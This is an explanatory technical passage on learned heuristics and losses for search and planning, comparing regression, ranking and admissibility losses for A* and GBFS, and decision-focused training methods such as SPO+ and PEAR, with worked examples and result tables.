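A program can also act without searching by scoring the actions available in the current state and taking the best one. A *Q-value* estimates the total cost of the best plan that starts with a given action. Using Q-values takes less computation than using state values, because the network only has to process the current state, not every successor.

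In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) tried to learn Q-values from optimal plans by minimising the mean absolute error. The plans supplied a target only for the action that the teacher, an optimal planner, had taken. The networks learned those targets well, with average errors between 0.54 and 2.15. But the values they gave the other actions differed from that of the teacher's action by less than 1 on average. The resulting choices were often close to random, despite the low error on the training plans.

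The researchers kept the regression and added a penalty for each action a that the teacher had not taken:

penalty = max(0, h*(s) + 1 − Q(s, a))

The penalty is zero once an untaken action has a value at least 1 above the teacher's cost-to-go. It only pushes values up, so it doesn't require the action's true cost. Like the logistic loss, it treats untaken actions as worse than the teacher's even when they are equally good. The average difference in value between the teacher's action and the others rose to between 4.7 and 7.7. In two of the three networks, the error on the teacher's own actions also fell.

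On seven competition domains, a network trained on state values solved 27.0% of the problems within a minute, and the one with penalised Q-values solved 57.9%. A version that used an admissible heuristic to set higher targets for some untaken actions solved 59.7%. LAMA-first, a strong conventional planner, solved 54.9%.

Speed explains some of this difference, since Q-values are faster to compute. But the penalised Q-values also did better in a separate test that limited the number of actions instead of the running time. On Logistics, one network handled problems up to size 47 with state values, 50 with unpenalised Q-values, and 100, the test's maximum, with penalised Q-values. Müller and colleagues combined accurate values with an ordering constraint, so their results don't show that the values were unnecessary. Value learning is also still used for search itself, as in the action-value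 heuristic of Aichmüller and colleagues.

Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli (2026) go further in *GADAR* and use no values. Their network takes a domain description, the current state and the goal, and picks an action type and the objects to apply it to. They train it to match a planner's choices. They argue that distances to a goal have no common scale across domains, but choosing the best action in a state doesn't require one.

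After training on seven domains, the network solved an average of 22.6% of the test problems in an eighth, unseen domain, compared with 3.3% for random legal actions. Action ranking can therefore transfer to new domains, but the study did not include a version trained on costs, so it does not show that regression would have done worse. A comparison with simpler versions suggests that much of the success came from how the network represents the domain. Without some related features and the layer that links actions to the ones they make possible, the network solved 0.6%.

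*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using board games. It trains a game-playing program by restarting games from positions where the program still has a lot to learn. One network estimates a numerical score for each position, and another learns to rank the positions. The ranking network led to stronger training results in all three games tested, and the positions it selected had higher true scores. The task is to pick the top few positions from a large set, which is similar to choosing from an open list.

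### Is ranking easier to learn?

Chrestien and colleagues also give theoretical reasons to expect ranking to work better. One concerns the amount of data. For n independent training examples, standard bounds on the error of a classifier shrink roughly like √(ln n / n), and the bound they use for regression shrinks at nearly the same rate. But a ranking loss trains on pairs, and they assume that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of states. Substituting n² for n gives

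√(2 ln n) / n

With 10,000 states and all constants ignored, the regression rate is about 0.031 and the ranking rate about 0.0004, more than seventy times smaller.

But the bound requires independent examples, and pairs that share a state are not independent. A hundred states form 4,950 pairs, but each state appears in 99 of them, so one unusual state affects all 99. If the pairs could not share states, 10,000 states would give only 5,000 pairs and a rate of about 0.041, slightly worse than the rate for regression. Chrestien and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are not independent and call the rates illustrative.

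The quadratic growth is doubtful too. A search only compares states within one problem, so the number of pairs grows quadratically with the length of a plan but only linearly with the number of training problems. Also, one bound limits the share of misordered pairs and the other limits the size of a numerical error, so a faster rate for one doesn't imply a better search. In practice, Hao and colleagues got better results with far fewer pairs, although their network and comparisons also differed in other ways.

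*On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) makes a more careful argument about a related problem, in which a program must choose the best new design using only a fixed set of designs that have already been scored. It concludes that pairwise ranking outperforms MSE if the best designs are hard to separate from slightly worse ones, the ranking model achieves a low training loss without being too complex, and the new designs are not too different from the old ones. The intuition is that training with MSE uses part of a model's capacity to fit the scores of bad designs. However, the conclusion rests on comparing two upper bounds, and a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error in a particular case.

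The remaining argument for ranking is that it has more correct answers. There is only one h*, but many heuristics put the states in the right order. This is clearly true for GBFS, because doubling, squaring or taking the logarithm of positive heuristic values leaves their order unchanged, so GBFS expands the same states. Chrestien and colleagues conjecture that having more solutions makes ranking easier to learn, but they do not prove it. One obstacle to a proof is that h* itself may fail the ranking condition because of ties, so a solution to the regression problem does not always solve the ranking problem.

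They state the argument for ranking losses in general, but A* adds g to the heuristic, so rescaling h can change the order. On the five-state graph, the three A* conditions can be rewritten as

h(B) > h(C) − 6, h(B) > h(D) − 2 and h(B) > h(E) + 2

Many sets of values satisfy these inequalities, so more than one heuristic is still correct for A*. Adding the same number to every value is also harmless. But the exact values satisfy each inequality by a margin of only 1, and multiplying them by a constant can violate an inequality. Halving all the values gives B a score of 9.5 and the goal a score of 10, so A* expands B unnecessarily. Doubling them gives B a score of 14 and C a score of 18, so A* expands B first and returns the path that costs 11.

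## When does a search need accurate values and not only the right order?

A heuristic that ranks states perfectly guides A* straight to a lowest-cost path, but it doesn't prove that the path has the lowest cost. A proof has to rule out every path the search did not follow. An admissible heuristic makes this possible because any solution that continues from s by the route found so far costs at least g(s) + h(s).

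On the five-state graph, A* with exact values stops at a path that costs 10 while B is still on the open list with a score of 11. Every path through B therefore costs at least 11, so A* does not need to expand B. A heuristic trained only to rank might give B a score of 500. A* would still stop at the same path, but B's score would provide no information about the cost of going through B.

### How much an overestimate can cost

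An overestimate of 1.5 at C made A* miss the shortest path on this graph. Any overestimate of more than 1 does the same, because C's score then exceeds 11 and A* reaches the goal through B first.

The loss is only 1 here, even if the overestimate is 100, because the other path costs only 1 more than the best path. If the edge from A to B cost 11.9 instead of 8, the other path would cost 14.9, and an overestimate of 5 at C would cause a loss of 4.9.

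The loss can never exceed the overestimate. Suppose h is at most e too high at every state on some optimal path, and 0 at the goal. Suppose also that A* *reopens* states, meaning that it returns an expanded state to the open list when it finds a cheaper route to it. Then the path it returns costs at most e more than the optimal cost C*:

1. Until A* stops, the open list contains a state s on the optimal path that A* has reached by a cheapest route. At first this is the start. When A* expands such a state, it also reaches the next state on the path by a cheapest route. If it has already expanded that state at the same cost, the argument moves on to the one after it.
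2. For this state, g(s) + h*(s) = C*, so its score g(s) + h(s) is at most C* + e.
3. A* stops only when a goal has the lowest score on the open list. Since h is 0 at the goal, that score is the cost of the path found, which is therefore at most C* + e.

With e = 0, this proves that A* with an admissible heuristic finds a lowest-cost path. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026) prove the general bound in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**. An earlier bound, by Valenzano and others, added up the excess wherever h dropped by more than the cost of a step along the path. If h is 1 too high at every second state of a 20-step path with unit costs, the earlier bound allows a loss of 10 and the newer one a loss of 1.

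### Why squared error is the wrong loss here too

A heuristic can have a low mean squared error (MSE) and still greatly overestimate the distance from some states to the goal. If its estimate is 100 too high for one state in a million and exact for the rest, the MSE is 0.01, but the search could return a path that is 100 longer than the shortest one.

Squared error also penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally. Suppose two states look so similar that a network gives them the same value, but their true costs-to-go are 4 and 8. The MSE is lowest at 6, which is 2 too high for the first state. The largest admissible value is 4, which doubles the MSE from 4 to 8.

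A one-sided loss penalises overestimates more heavily than underestimates. *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search* (Sahay, 2026) multiplies the squared error by 100 when the estimate is too high. For the two similar states, the best value under this loss is 4.04, which is much better than 6 but still slightly too high for the first state. With a larger penalty, the value would get closer to 4 but never reach it.

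### The Cross-Entropy Admissibility loss

Futuhi and Sturtevant avoid fractional values by treating the task as classification. When every move costs 1, the possible costs are whole numbers, and the network assigns a probability p_k to each cost k. The heuristic value is the most probable cost. If the correct value is v, the usual classification loss, *cross-entropy*, is −log p_v. This loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread, so it penalizes probability on v + 1 no more than probability on v − 1.

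Their Cross-Entropy Admissibility (CEA) loss is

−log [ Σ (k/v)^β p_k, summed over k from 1 to v ] − η log p_v

The sum counts probability on the correct value in full, probability on lower values in part, and probability on higher values not at all. For example, if v is 4 and β is 1, probability on 3 has a weight of three-quarters and probability on 5 has a weight of zero. The second term is ordinary cross-entropy with a small weight η, which keeps the network from predicting values that are too low.

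For the two states with costs of 4 and 8, cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives each value a probability of ½, so the choice between them is arbitrary. With β = 1, and ignoring the small second term, the CEA loss is lowest when all the probability is on 4. But because the loss is an average, if 99 similar states had a cost of 8 and only one had a cost of 4, the probability of 4 that minimizes the loss would be 2%, and the network would overestimate that one state's cost. With β = 0.01, the loss penalizes underestimates so little that all the probability would move back to 4. Futuhi and Sturtevant therefore lower β and η during training if the network stops improving.

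They tested the loss on *pattern databases* for the Rubik's cube. A pattern database stores the minimum number of moves needed to solve part of a puzzle when the rest is ignored. One of theirs covers only the eight corner pieces and has 88,179,840 entries. Solving the whole cube also solves its corners, so an entry never exceeds the number of moves the whole cube needs. The network has to reproduce the table in much less memory.

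| Pieces covered | Overestimates per million, cross-entropy | Overestimates per million, CEA | Average value, full table | Average value, CEA | Average value, compressed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 2,000 | 0.3 | 8.76 | 8.76 | 6.84 |
| 7 edges | 14,000 | 20 | 8.51 | 7.45 | 6.83 |
| 6 edges | 90,000 | 90 | 7.65 | 6.92 | 6.68 |

The compressed table takes about as much memory as the network. It replaces groups of entries with their minimum, so it never overestimates. The average value also matters, because a heuristic of 0 everywhere is admissible but useless. The CEA networks have higher average values than the compressed tables, so they keep more information. In a search with the corner heuristic, using the network instead of the compressed table cut the number of generated states by more than half.

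Futuhi and Sturtevant give the rate of overestimates as around one in a million. Across four networks, including one that learned the difference between two tables and had a rate of 3 per million, the rates range from 0.3 to 90 per million. They call the corner network fully admissible, but its rate of 0.3 per million is about 26 entries, and their breakdown of the errors adds up to 202. However, these errors are overestimates relative to the table, and a value above the table's entry may still be below the minimum number of moves needed to solve the whole cube.

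### The price of avoiding overestimates

Sahay trained networks without a table of correct values, using Bellman targets lowered by 0.1 and the one-sided squared loss. Sahay then calibrated each network by subtracting its largest overestimate on 10,000 scrambled positions from all its values. The calibrated heuristic never falls below a simple admissible one, such as the Manhattan distance, which adds up how far each tile is from its target. On the 2 × 2 Rubik's cube, A* was limited to 1,000 nodes.

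| Puzzle | Heuristic | States overestimated | Problems solved | Average nodes expanded | Excess path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle | Manhattan distance | 0% | 100% | 17.5 | 0% |
| 8-puzzle | MSE network | 34% | 100% | 11.7 | 0% |
| 8-puzzle | calibrated network | 0% | 100% | 13.8 | 0% |
| 2 × 2 cube | 0 everywhere | 0% | 2% | 735.0 | 0% |
| 2 × 2 cube | MSE network | 24% | 74% | 141.7 | 0.03% |
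| 2 × 2 cube | calibrated network | 0% | 58% | 212.3 | 0% |

On the cube, avoiding overestimates reduced the share of problems solved by 16 percentage points. The one-sided network solved only 58% even before calibration, so the drop came from the training, not the final subtraction. A user who accepts slightly longer solutions can solve many more problems. When Sahay ran weighted A* with the MSE network, multiplying h by 1.5, the search solved 82% of the problems, with paths 2.1% longer than the optimum.

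The MSE network overestimated a third of the 8-puzzle states, yet A* found a shortest solution every time. The bound on the loss may explain why. Each move in this puzzle shifts the blank square by one, so the solutions from a given position all have an odd length or all have an even length. Any longer solution therefore has at least two extra moves, and overestimates of less than 2 cannot cause any loss. Sahay does not report the size of the overestimates, but many may have been harmless for this reason.

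Calibration can also slow a search down, because it lowers the values of other states while the goal's value stays at 0. This kind of underestimate made A* so slow in the twenty-subtask problem.

### Tested and proved admissibility

Finding no overestimates in a sample doesn't prove that there are none. If 10,000 random states contain no overestimate, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. The 2 × 2 cube has about 3.7 million states, so at that rate about 1,100 of them would be overestimated.

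The check on the cube was also too lenient. The true distances to the solution were hard to compute, so Sahay compared the network's values with the number of random turns used to scramble the cube. Suppose ten random turns produce a position that is only six turns from the solution. A value of 8 is 2 too high, but it passes the check because it is below 10. Sahay describes this calibration as conservative, but it can miss overestimates and subtract too little from the network's values.

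The 3 × 3 Lights Out puzzle is small enough that Sahay could check all 512 states. The MSE network overestimated 69 of them, and the one-sided network overestimated none. However, the sampled test on the same puzzle had found no overestimates for the MSE network. Chance is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because a sample of 10,000 scrambles should include most of the 512 states. The two tests may have used different networks.

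In *Optimal Search with Neural Networks* (2022), Li, Chen and colleagues correct a classifier so that it doesn't overestimate any entry in a table. One method adds up the network's probabilities from the lowest value upwards and returns the first value at which the total reaches a threshold q. They check every entry and set q low enough that none is too high. In one sliding-puzzle example, the network gave a probability of 0.99 to the value 2 for a state whose correct value was 1. Correcting this required a q of about 10⁻¹⁸, which also lowered another state's value from the correct 9 to 7. Their other method trains a second network on the states that the first one overestimates and uses the lower of the two values. Two networks were enough for a table with 500 million entries.

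If a problem has too many states to check, the heuristic has to be admissible by construction. *Learning Admissible Heuristics via Cost Partitioning* (Barral, Cappart and colleagues, 2026) does this. It starts from several simplified versions of a planning problem, each of which ignores some details. The optimal solution of each version gives an admissible heuristic, but adding these heuristics together may count the same action twice.

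Suppose a van must drive to a town at a cost of 10 and deliver two parcels there, at costs of 3 and 4. The true cost is 17. One simplified version includes only the first parcel and costs 13, and the other includes only the second and costs 14. Their sum, 27, is too high, and the larger value, 14, is too low. *Cost partitioning* splits each action's cost between the versions. If the first version gets 6 of the driving cost and the second gets 4, they cost 6 + 3 = 9 and 4 + 4 = 8, which add up to 17.

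A bad split lowers the sum, but no split raises it above the optimal cost of the real problem. If the cost of delivering the first parcel is assigned to the second version, which doesn't need that action, the sum falls to 6 + 8 = 14. An optimal plan for the real problem also solves every simplified version, so each version's cheapest solution costs at most what that plan costs in that version. Those costs add up to no more than the plan's full cost.

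Barral and colleagues train a network to predict a good split for each state. The network's last step turns its scores into positive shares that always add up to 1, so the heuristic is admissible whatever the network has learned. A large training loss can slow the search but cannot make the answer wrong. They describe their heuristic as the first machine-learned one with guaranteed admissibility. Li and colleagues' earlier methods also guarantee admissibility, but only where a program can check every entry.

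This guarantee took a lot of computing time in practice. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, the best learned versions solved 137 of 348 problems. A conventional method that quickly computes a reasonable split at each state solved 285, and one that computes the optimal split at each state solved 157. Predicting the split took only 3.42% of the learned heuristic's evaluation time. Preparing the network's inputs and solving the simplified versions took most of the rest, so a faster implementation could narrow the gap.

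### Comparing states far apart on the open list

Values also matter when nobody needs a proof. A search compares states from distant parts of the problem, so their values must be on the same scale, whereas a program that acts without searching only compares the actions available in its current state.

An error shared by all the actions in a state cancels out when a program compares those actions with each other, but not when it compares them with actions in other states. Suppose a network estimates the total cost of finishing the task with each action. In one state the true costs are 10 and 12, and the network outputs 5 and 7. In another the true costs are 8 and 9, and it outputs 7 and 8. It ranks the actions correctly within each state, so a program that takes the best action chooses well in both. But a greedy search with both states on its open list would continue from the first, because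 5 is less than 7, although the second is closer to the goal.

This is one of the two reasons Aichmüller and colleagues give for the weaker results of weighted A* on large block-stacking problems. The gap was much larger on Spanner, while on Floortile and Sokoban the search did better:

| Domain | Solved by taking the best action | Solved by weighted A* |
|---|---|---|
| Spanner | 100% | 27% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% |
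| Transport | 73% | 57% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% |

The network processes a state together with all its possible actions, which helps it compare those actions but does not encourage a common scale for values across states. On the training problems, the scale was good enough that the search eventually expanded few states outside the final plan. As problems got larger, the scale got worse sooner than the ranking of actions within each state did. However, weighted A* also had a limit of 10,000 expansions or one hour, and the experiment does not separate the effect of the scale from that of the huge number of possible actions.

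In Sokoban, search helped because it can return to an earlier state after a bad move. On a separate set of 1,000 puzzles the same size as the training puzzles, taking the best action solved 681, while weighted A* solved all of them with an average of 207 expansions.

### Order, scale or bound

What a heuristic has to get right depends on how a program uses it:

| Use | What the values must get right |
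|---|---|
| Taking the best action without searching | The order of the actions within each state |
| Finding any solution with GBFS | The order of states across the open list |
| Finding a cheap solution with A* | Differences between states, in the same units as the edge costs |
| Finding a provably cheapest solution with A* | A bound: no value above the true cost-to-go |
| Finding a solution within e of the cheapest with A* | A bound: no value more than e above the true cost-to-go |

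The first two uses need only the right order, so ranking losses suit them. A* also needs h to have the right scale, because it adds h to the path cost so far. A ranking loss designed for A* includes that cost, so training with it can give h the right scale, but it does not make h a bound.

A program can also get the order and the bound from different heuristics. The first step of the proof above holds for any expansion order, as long as the search reopens states. The lowest g + h on the open list is therefore a lower bound on the optimal cost if h is admissible. On the five-state graph, GBFS returns the path that costs 11 while C is still on the open list with g + h* = 10. The user knows from this that the path costs at most 1 more than the cheapest one, even though GBFS ignored g when it chose the path.

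## Should a predictor be trained on the cost of the decisions it leads to?

Ranking losses suit a search because they penalise errors in the comparisons that the search makes. *Decision-focused learning* goes further by training an estimator on the quality of the decisions its output leads to, usually measured by regret.

The argument for training a predictor on the decisions it leads to is that MSE treats errors of equal size as equally harmful, although many do no harm. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, give the example of three routes that take 10, 12 and 30 minutes. If an estimator puts the third route at 50 minutes and gets the others right, its squared error is 400, but the driver still takes the fastest route. If it puts the first at 11.1 minutes and the second at 10.9, the squared errors add up to only 2.42, but the driver takes the second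 route and loses two minutes.

The choice of training loss matters most when a model is too simple to be accurate everywhere. In Liu's two-route example, the least-squares line puts the switch between routes near x = 4 instead of x = 1, so the driver takes the wrong route for every x in between. That is three trips in eight if x is spread evenly from 0 to 8. Another line fits the data worse but puts the switch near x = 1, so its decisions are nearly optimal.

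### Why regret is hard to train on

Like the 0–1 error, regret is flat except where the decision changes, so gradient descent, which changes a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, has no direction to follow. Liu proves that even after averaging over random travel times, the expected regret for a single case has a gradient of zero at almost every prediction, because the prediction affects it only through the decision. Averaging over cases with different features can produce a slope, since a small change in the model then changes the decision in a few of them. But on a finite training set, the average is still constant between jumps.

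Training on regret is also difficult in practice, because each evaluation of the regret requires running the solver and knowing the true cost of every option. A driver who recorded times only for the roads they took can fit a regression to those times, but cannot compute the regret.

### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced regret with a convex loss called SPO+, short for "smart predict-then-optimise". With c for the true costs, ĉ for the estimates and w*(·) for the solver's decision, the formula that Mandi and colleagues give simplifies to

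SPO+ = (2ĉ − c)·w*(c) − (2ĉ − c)·w*(2ĉ − c)

The vector 2ĉ − c equals c + 2(ĉ − c), the true costs plus twice the prediction error. The loss is the total cost of the truly best decision minus the lowest total cost of any feasible decision, with both computed from this vector.

SPO+ is never smaller than the regret:

1. The decision w*(2ĉ − c) is the cheapest one under the costs 2ĉ − c. Replacing it with w*(ĉ) can only lower the right-hand side, so SPO+ ≥ (2ĉ − c)·(w*(c) − w*(ĉ)).
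2. This equals 2ĉ·(w*(c) − w*(ĉ)) + c·(w*(ĉ) − w*(c)).
3. The first term is never negative, because w*(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under ĉ. The second term is the regret.

For the driver, whose routes really take 10 and 11 minutes, SPO+ is max(0, 1 − 2g), where g is the predicted time of the slower route minus that of the faster one:

| Estimates | MSE | Regret | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
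| 20 and 30 | 230.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.4 and 10.6 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10.6 and 10.4 | 0.36 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 12 and 9 | 4 | 1 | 7 |

Unlike regret, SPO+ has a useful gradient, 2(w*(c) − w*(2ĉ − c)), which is (2, −2) for estimates of 10.6 and 10.4. Gradient descent therefore lowers the first estimate and raises the second. It continues after the estimates are in the right order, until the gap between them is half the true gap. A drawback of convexity is that SPO+ keeps growing with the error while the regret stays at 1, as the last row shows.

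Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ is consistent with regret, but only under certain conditions. The model class must contain the true relationship, and the costs must be distributed symmetrically around their mean. Without symmetry, SPO+ can fail where least squares succeeds. Suppose the second route is one minute faster than the first on 70% of days and five minutes slower on the other 30%. On average it is 0.8 minutes slower, so the driver should take the first route. For a predicted gap g between −0.5 and 2.5, the expected SPO+ loss is

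0.7 × (2g + 1) + 0.3 × (5 − 2g) = 2.2 + 0.8g

This is lowest at g = −0.5, and values outside the range do no better. The trained model predicts that the second route is half a minute faster, so the driver loses 0.8 minutes per trip on average. Least squares predicts the correct gap of 0.8 minutes.

### Smoothing the decision

Other methods keep the regret but make the decision change gradually. One way is to add a small quadratic term to the optimiser's objective, (λ/2) times the sum of the squared decision variables. The driver can then split the trip between the routes, and the share on the first route is

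½ + g/(2λ), limited to values between 0 and 1

With λ = 1 and estimates of 10.6 and 10.4, the share is 0.4. Increasing g raises the share, so training has a slope to follow. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives −0.5, so the share is 0 and the slope is zero again. A large λ distorts the estimates instead. With λ = 2, even exact estimates put only three-quarters of the trip on the faster route, so training that uses the true times exaggerates the gap to put the whole trip on that route.

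Perturbation methods add random noise to the estimates, solve the problem repeatedly and average the decisions. If each of the two estimates gets normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 minute, the solver picks the faster route about 44% of the time. This share changes smoothly with the estimates, but measuring it takes many solver runs.

### Filtering the prediction error

PEAR, the method in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, filters out the errors that don't affect the decision in three steps:

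1. Solve the problem with the estimated costs.
2. Find the *active* constraints, the ones that hold with equality at the solution. Small changes in the estimates can only move the decision in directions that keep these constraints satisfied.
3. Take the prediction error ĉ − c and remove the part that is perpendicular to those directions. If the objective is curved, rescale the error by the curvature, so that it counts for more in flat directions.

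For a linear problem, PEAR uses the same quadratic term as above. Suppose λ = 1 and the driver's estimates are 15.6 and 15.4 minutes, so the errors are 5.6 and 4.4. The active constraint is that the two routes' shares add up to 1, so the decision can only shift share from one route to the other. Removing the average error of 5 leaves a gradient of 0.6 and −0.6, the same as for estimates of 10.6 and 10.4. A gradient step on the MSE would mostly lower both estimates together, which does not affect the choice.

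The paper proves that the filtered error is the exact gradient of regret if the objective is strictly convex and small changes leave the same constraints active. For a linear problem, it is therefore exact only for the smoothed version. When the solution puts the whole trip on one route, the filter removes all of the error, so the gradient is zero even if the route is wrong. PEAR can add back some of the removed error so that training can continue, but it scales this addition to the size of the filtered gradient, so it adds nothing when that gradient is exactly zero.

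### Why plain regression can learn faster

Training on decisions has a statistical disadvantage, which Hu and colleagues demonstrate with the earlier example, where the expected cost of a decision z is xz. The true relationship is f(x) = x, and the learner chooses among candidates x − t, each with an average regret of t²/2.

The observed costs also contain noise with variance σ². Least squares sets t to the average of the x values minus the average of the observed costs. After n observations, this estimate has mean 0 and variance σ²/n, so its expected regret is σ²/(2n). With σ = 1, that is 0.005 for 100 observations and 0.0005 for 1,000.

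Decision training instead picks the t whose decisions would have cost the least on the training data. Hu and colleagues ran both methods 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. Over that range, regret fell roughly 70-fold for regression and 16-fold for decision training (slopes of −1.02 and −0.669 on a log-log plot).

Decision training is slower because it discards information. Suppose there are only two observations, at x = −0.3 and x = 0.4, and no noise. Regression recovers t = 0 exactly, since either point determines the line. In decision training, every t from −0.3 up to 0.4 gives the same two decisions. The rule used in the experiment would choose −0.3, which has a regret of 0.045.

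In Liu's example, observations far from the switching point distort the least-squares fit because the fitted line has the wrong shape. In this example, the candidates have the right shape, so a cost observed anywhere helps locate where the line crosses zero. Whether a learner should ignore distant observations therefore depends on whether its model is correct.

The general result depends on how often two decisions are nearly tied. As in classification, a larger exponent α means fewer close calls: the share of cases in which the second-best decision costs at most δ more than the best one is no more than a constant times δ^α. For a correct model class, Hu and colleagues prove these rates, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

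| α | Decision training | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| 1 | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1) |
| 2 | n^(−3/4) | n^(−3/2) |

The example has α = 1, and the measured slopes closely match the row for that value. Hu and colleagues show that the slower rates cannot be improved in the worst case for a method that relies only on the best decision rule being in its class. Regression also uses the fact that the class contains the true cost function. Its faster rates require its error to be small for almost every case, not only on average. This holds for linear models and decision trees under suitable conditions.

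### What happens when the model is wrong

Hu and colleagues also compared least squares with SPO+ on a shortest-path problem with 40 roads. Five features determined the travel costs through a polynomial of degree 5, and the training sets had between 50 and 1,000 examples. The result depended on the model:

- With a linear model that included the right polynomial terms, regression had lower regret.
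- With a linear model of the five raw features, SPO+ had lower regret, although its decisions could still be poor.
- With a flexible kernel model, regression did almost as well as with the correct polynomial, and SPO+ did worse.

The kernel result matters in practice because people can use a kernel model without knowing the true formula. However, training the kernel model on SPO+ took so much computation that Hu and colleagues switched to an approximate method above 500 examples. The approximation may explain some of the SPO+ model's higher regret.

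A similar reversal occurs in nonlinear problems such as stock ordering. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two-stage training by maximum likelihood with decision training. When the model class contains the true distribution and the sample is large, two-stage training does better in the sense of *stochastic dominance*, meaning that it is no more likely than decision training to exceed any given level of regret. This is because regret then behaves like a squared error in the parameters, and maximum likelihood estimates the parameters as precisely as any standard method can in large samples. When the model class does not contain the true distribution, decision training does better in the same sense.

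This result describes the limit of unlimited data, where even a tiny misspecification reverses the order. It therefore doesn't show that decision training is nearly always better in practice, even though almost every real model is slightly wrong. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues studied finite samples in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025). They measure misspecification mainly by δ, the difference in cost between the decision that two-stage training reaches with unlimited data and the best decision any model in the class can produce.

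When δ is positive, decision training approaches a lower regret than two-stage training, and its regret fluctuates less around that limit. Suppose the regret is θ² for a parameter θ. Decision training approaches θ = 0, where an error of 0.1 in θ raises the regret by only 0.01. If two-stage training approaches θ = 0.5, where the regret is 0.25, an error of 0.1 changes the regret to 0.36 or 0.16, depending on its direction. In general, the fluctuations shrink like 1/n for decision training and like 1/√n for two-stage training. Maximum likelihood has an advantage only in a smaller term of order 1/n, and that advantage is certain only if the model is correct or nearly so.

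As a simplified example, suppose the average regret is K + δ + a/n for two-stage training and K + b/n for decision training, where n is the number of training examples, δ is the regret added by misspecification, and b is larger than a. Two-stage training is better as long as n is below (b − a)/δ. If b − a is 1, decision training becomes better above 100 examples when δ is 0.01, and above 10,000 when δ is 0.0001. So the larger the sample, the less misspecification is needed to justify decision training.

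The theorems compare how likely each method's regret is to exceed a given level. If δ is large compared with the statistical error, the regret of two-stage training almost certainly exceeds any level between the two limits, while that of decision training almost certainly stays below it. If the model is nearly correct, two-stage training is less likely to produce extremely large regrets, up to an error that shrinks as the sample grows. Between these two cases, the theorems don't establish which method has lower regret in general. The constants depend on the problem, so a user cannot read a threshold off the theorems. The proofs also assume smooth costs, so they don't cover shortest-path problems, where costs jump.

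### Benchmarks with a deliberately simple model

The experiments with PEAR show how the advantage of decision training grows as the model gets worse. The task is again a shortest path through 40 roads. Every method trains a linear model on 1,000 examples, but the true costs are a polynomial of the features. A higher degree therefore means more misspecification. The table gives regret as a percentage of the optimal cost:

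| Training method | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 0.135 | 1.967 | 6.561 | 15.428 |
| SPO+ | 0.120 | 0.761 | 2.281 | 4.403 |
| PEAR | 0.104 | 0.774 | 2.138 | 4.246 |
| DBB, a perturbation method | 0.509 | 2.131 | 7.003 | 14.828 |

Training with MSE leaves the driver only about 0.03 percentage points worse off than training with PEAR at degree 2, but 11 points worse off at degree 8. Training on decisions does not always help, since DBB did worse than MSE at every degree except 8. MSE was also the fastest to train, taking 6 to 9 seconds, compared with 24 to 38 for PEAR and 42 to 49 for SPO+.

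Random noise in the costs narrows the gap in regret between MSE and PEAR. At degree 8, the regret is 15.59% for MSE and 4.50% for PEAR when each cost varies by up to 10% in either direction, and 20.69% and 10.38% when it varies by up to 50%. Some of this regret is hindsight regret, which no predictor can avoid.

These are large gains for someone who has to use a linear model. But the benchmark does not include a flexible regression, which did well in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, so it does not show whether changing the loss works better than changing the model.

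Results on real data were less clear. For portfolios of large US stocks from 2010 to 2024, regret was 90.80% with MSE and 85.38% with PEAR, but the PEAR result varied by about 7 points between runs. PEAR also had a higher average annual return, 58.84% compared with 37.51% for MSE, but PEAR's return varied by about 19 points.

### A predictor tied to one task

An estimator that predicts travel times well is useful for any trip, while one trained on the decisions for a particular trip may not be. The PEAR study tested this by changing the constraints after training. When it moved the start and destination to different corners of the grid, the decision-focused methods got much worse, and MSE held up best. Roads that did not matter for the original trip can matter for the new one, and only MSE had given all roads equal weight.

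MSE also held up best when the portfolio optimiser was allowed to bet against stocks. But in a knapsack problem, where the optimiser picks the most valuable items that fit within a capacity, MSE got worse when the capacity was cut from 0.5 to 0.3. PEAR then had the lowest regret among the decision-focused methods. The paper suggests that knapsack decisions depend on the items' relative values, which decision training captures and which still matter at the lower capacity.

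Decision training also requires choosing which measure of regret to minimise. Mandi and colleagues compare a route that always takes 30 minutes with one that takes 20 minutes on 90% of days and 60 on the rest. The second route has the lower average regret, 3 minutes compared with 9. But an ambulance service may care more about the worst 10% of cases, where the regret is 30 minutes for the second route and 10 for the first.

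Their method gives more weight to training examples with a high loss, and it substantially reduced the worst regrets in tests where some options had rare but extreme costs. The solver still receives a single estimate for each cost, so to make it choose the first route, the model must predict more than 30 minutes for the second, although its average is 24. That prediction is no longer a forecast of the travel time and will mislead anyone who reads it as one.

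### Combining the two gradients

Since MSE gives a steady training signal and regret measures the quality of the decisions, several methods use both. The obvious approach is to minimise a weighted average of the two losses. But *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (Jeon, Bae and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a task of dividing an advertising budget among websites, the two gradients often pointed in conflicting directions. The prediction gradient was also typically 10 to 1,000 times larger, so it dominated the sum.

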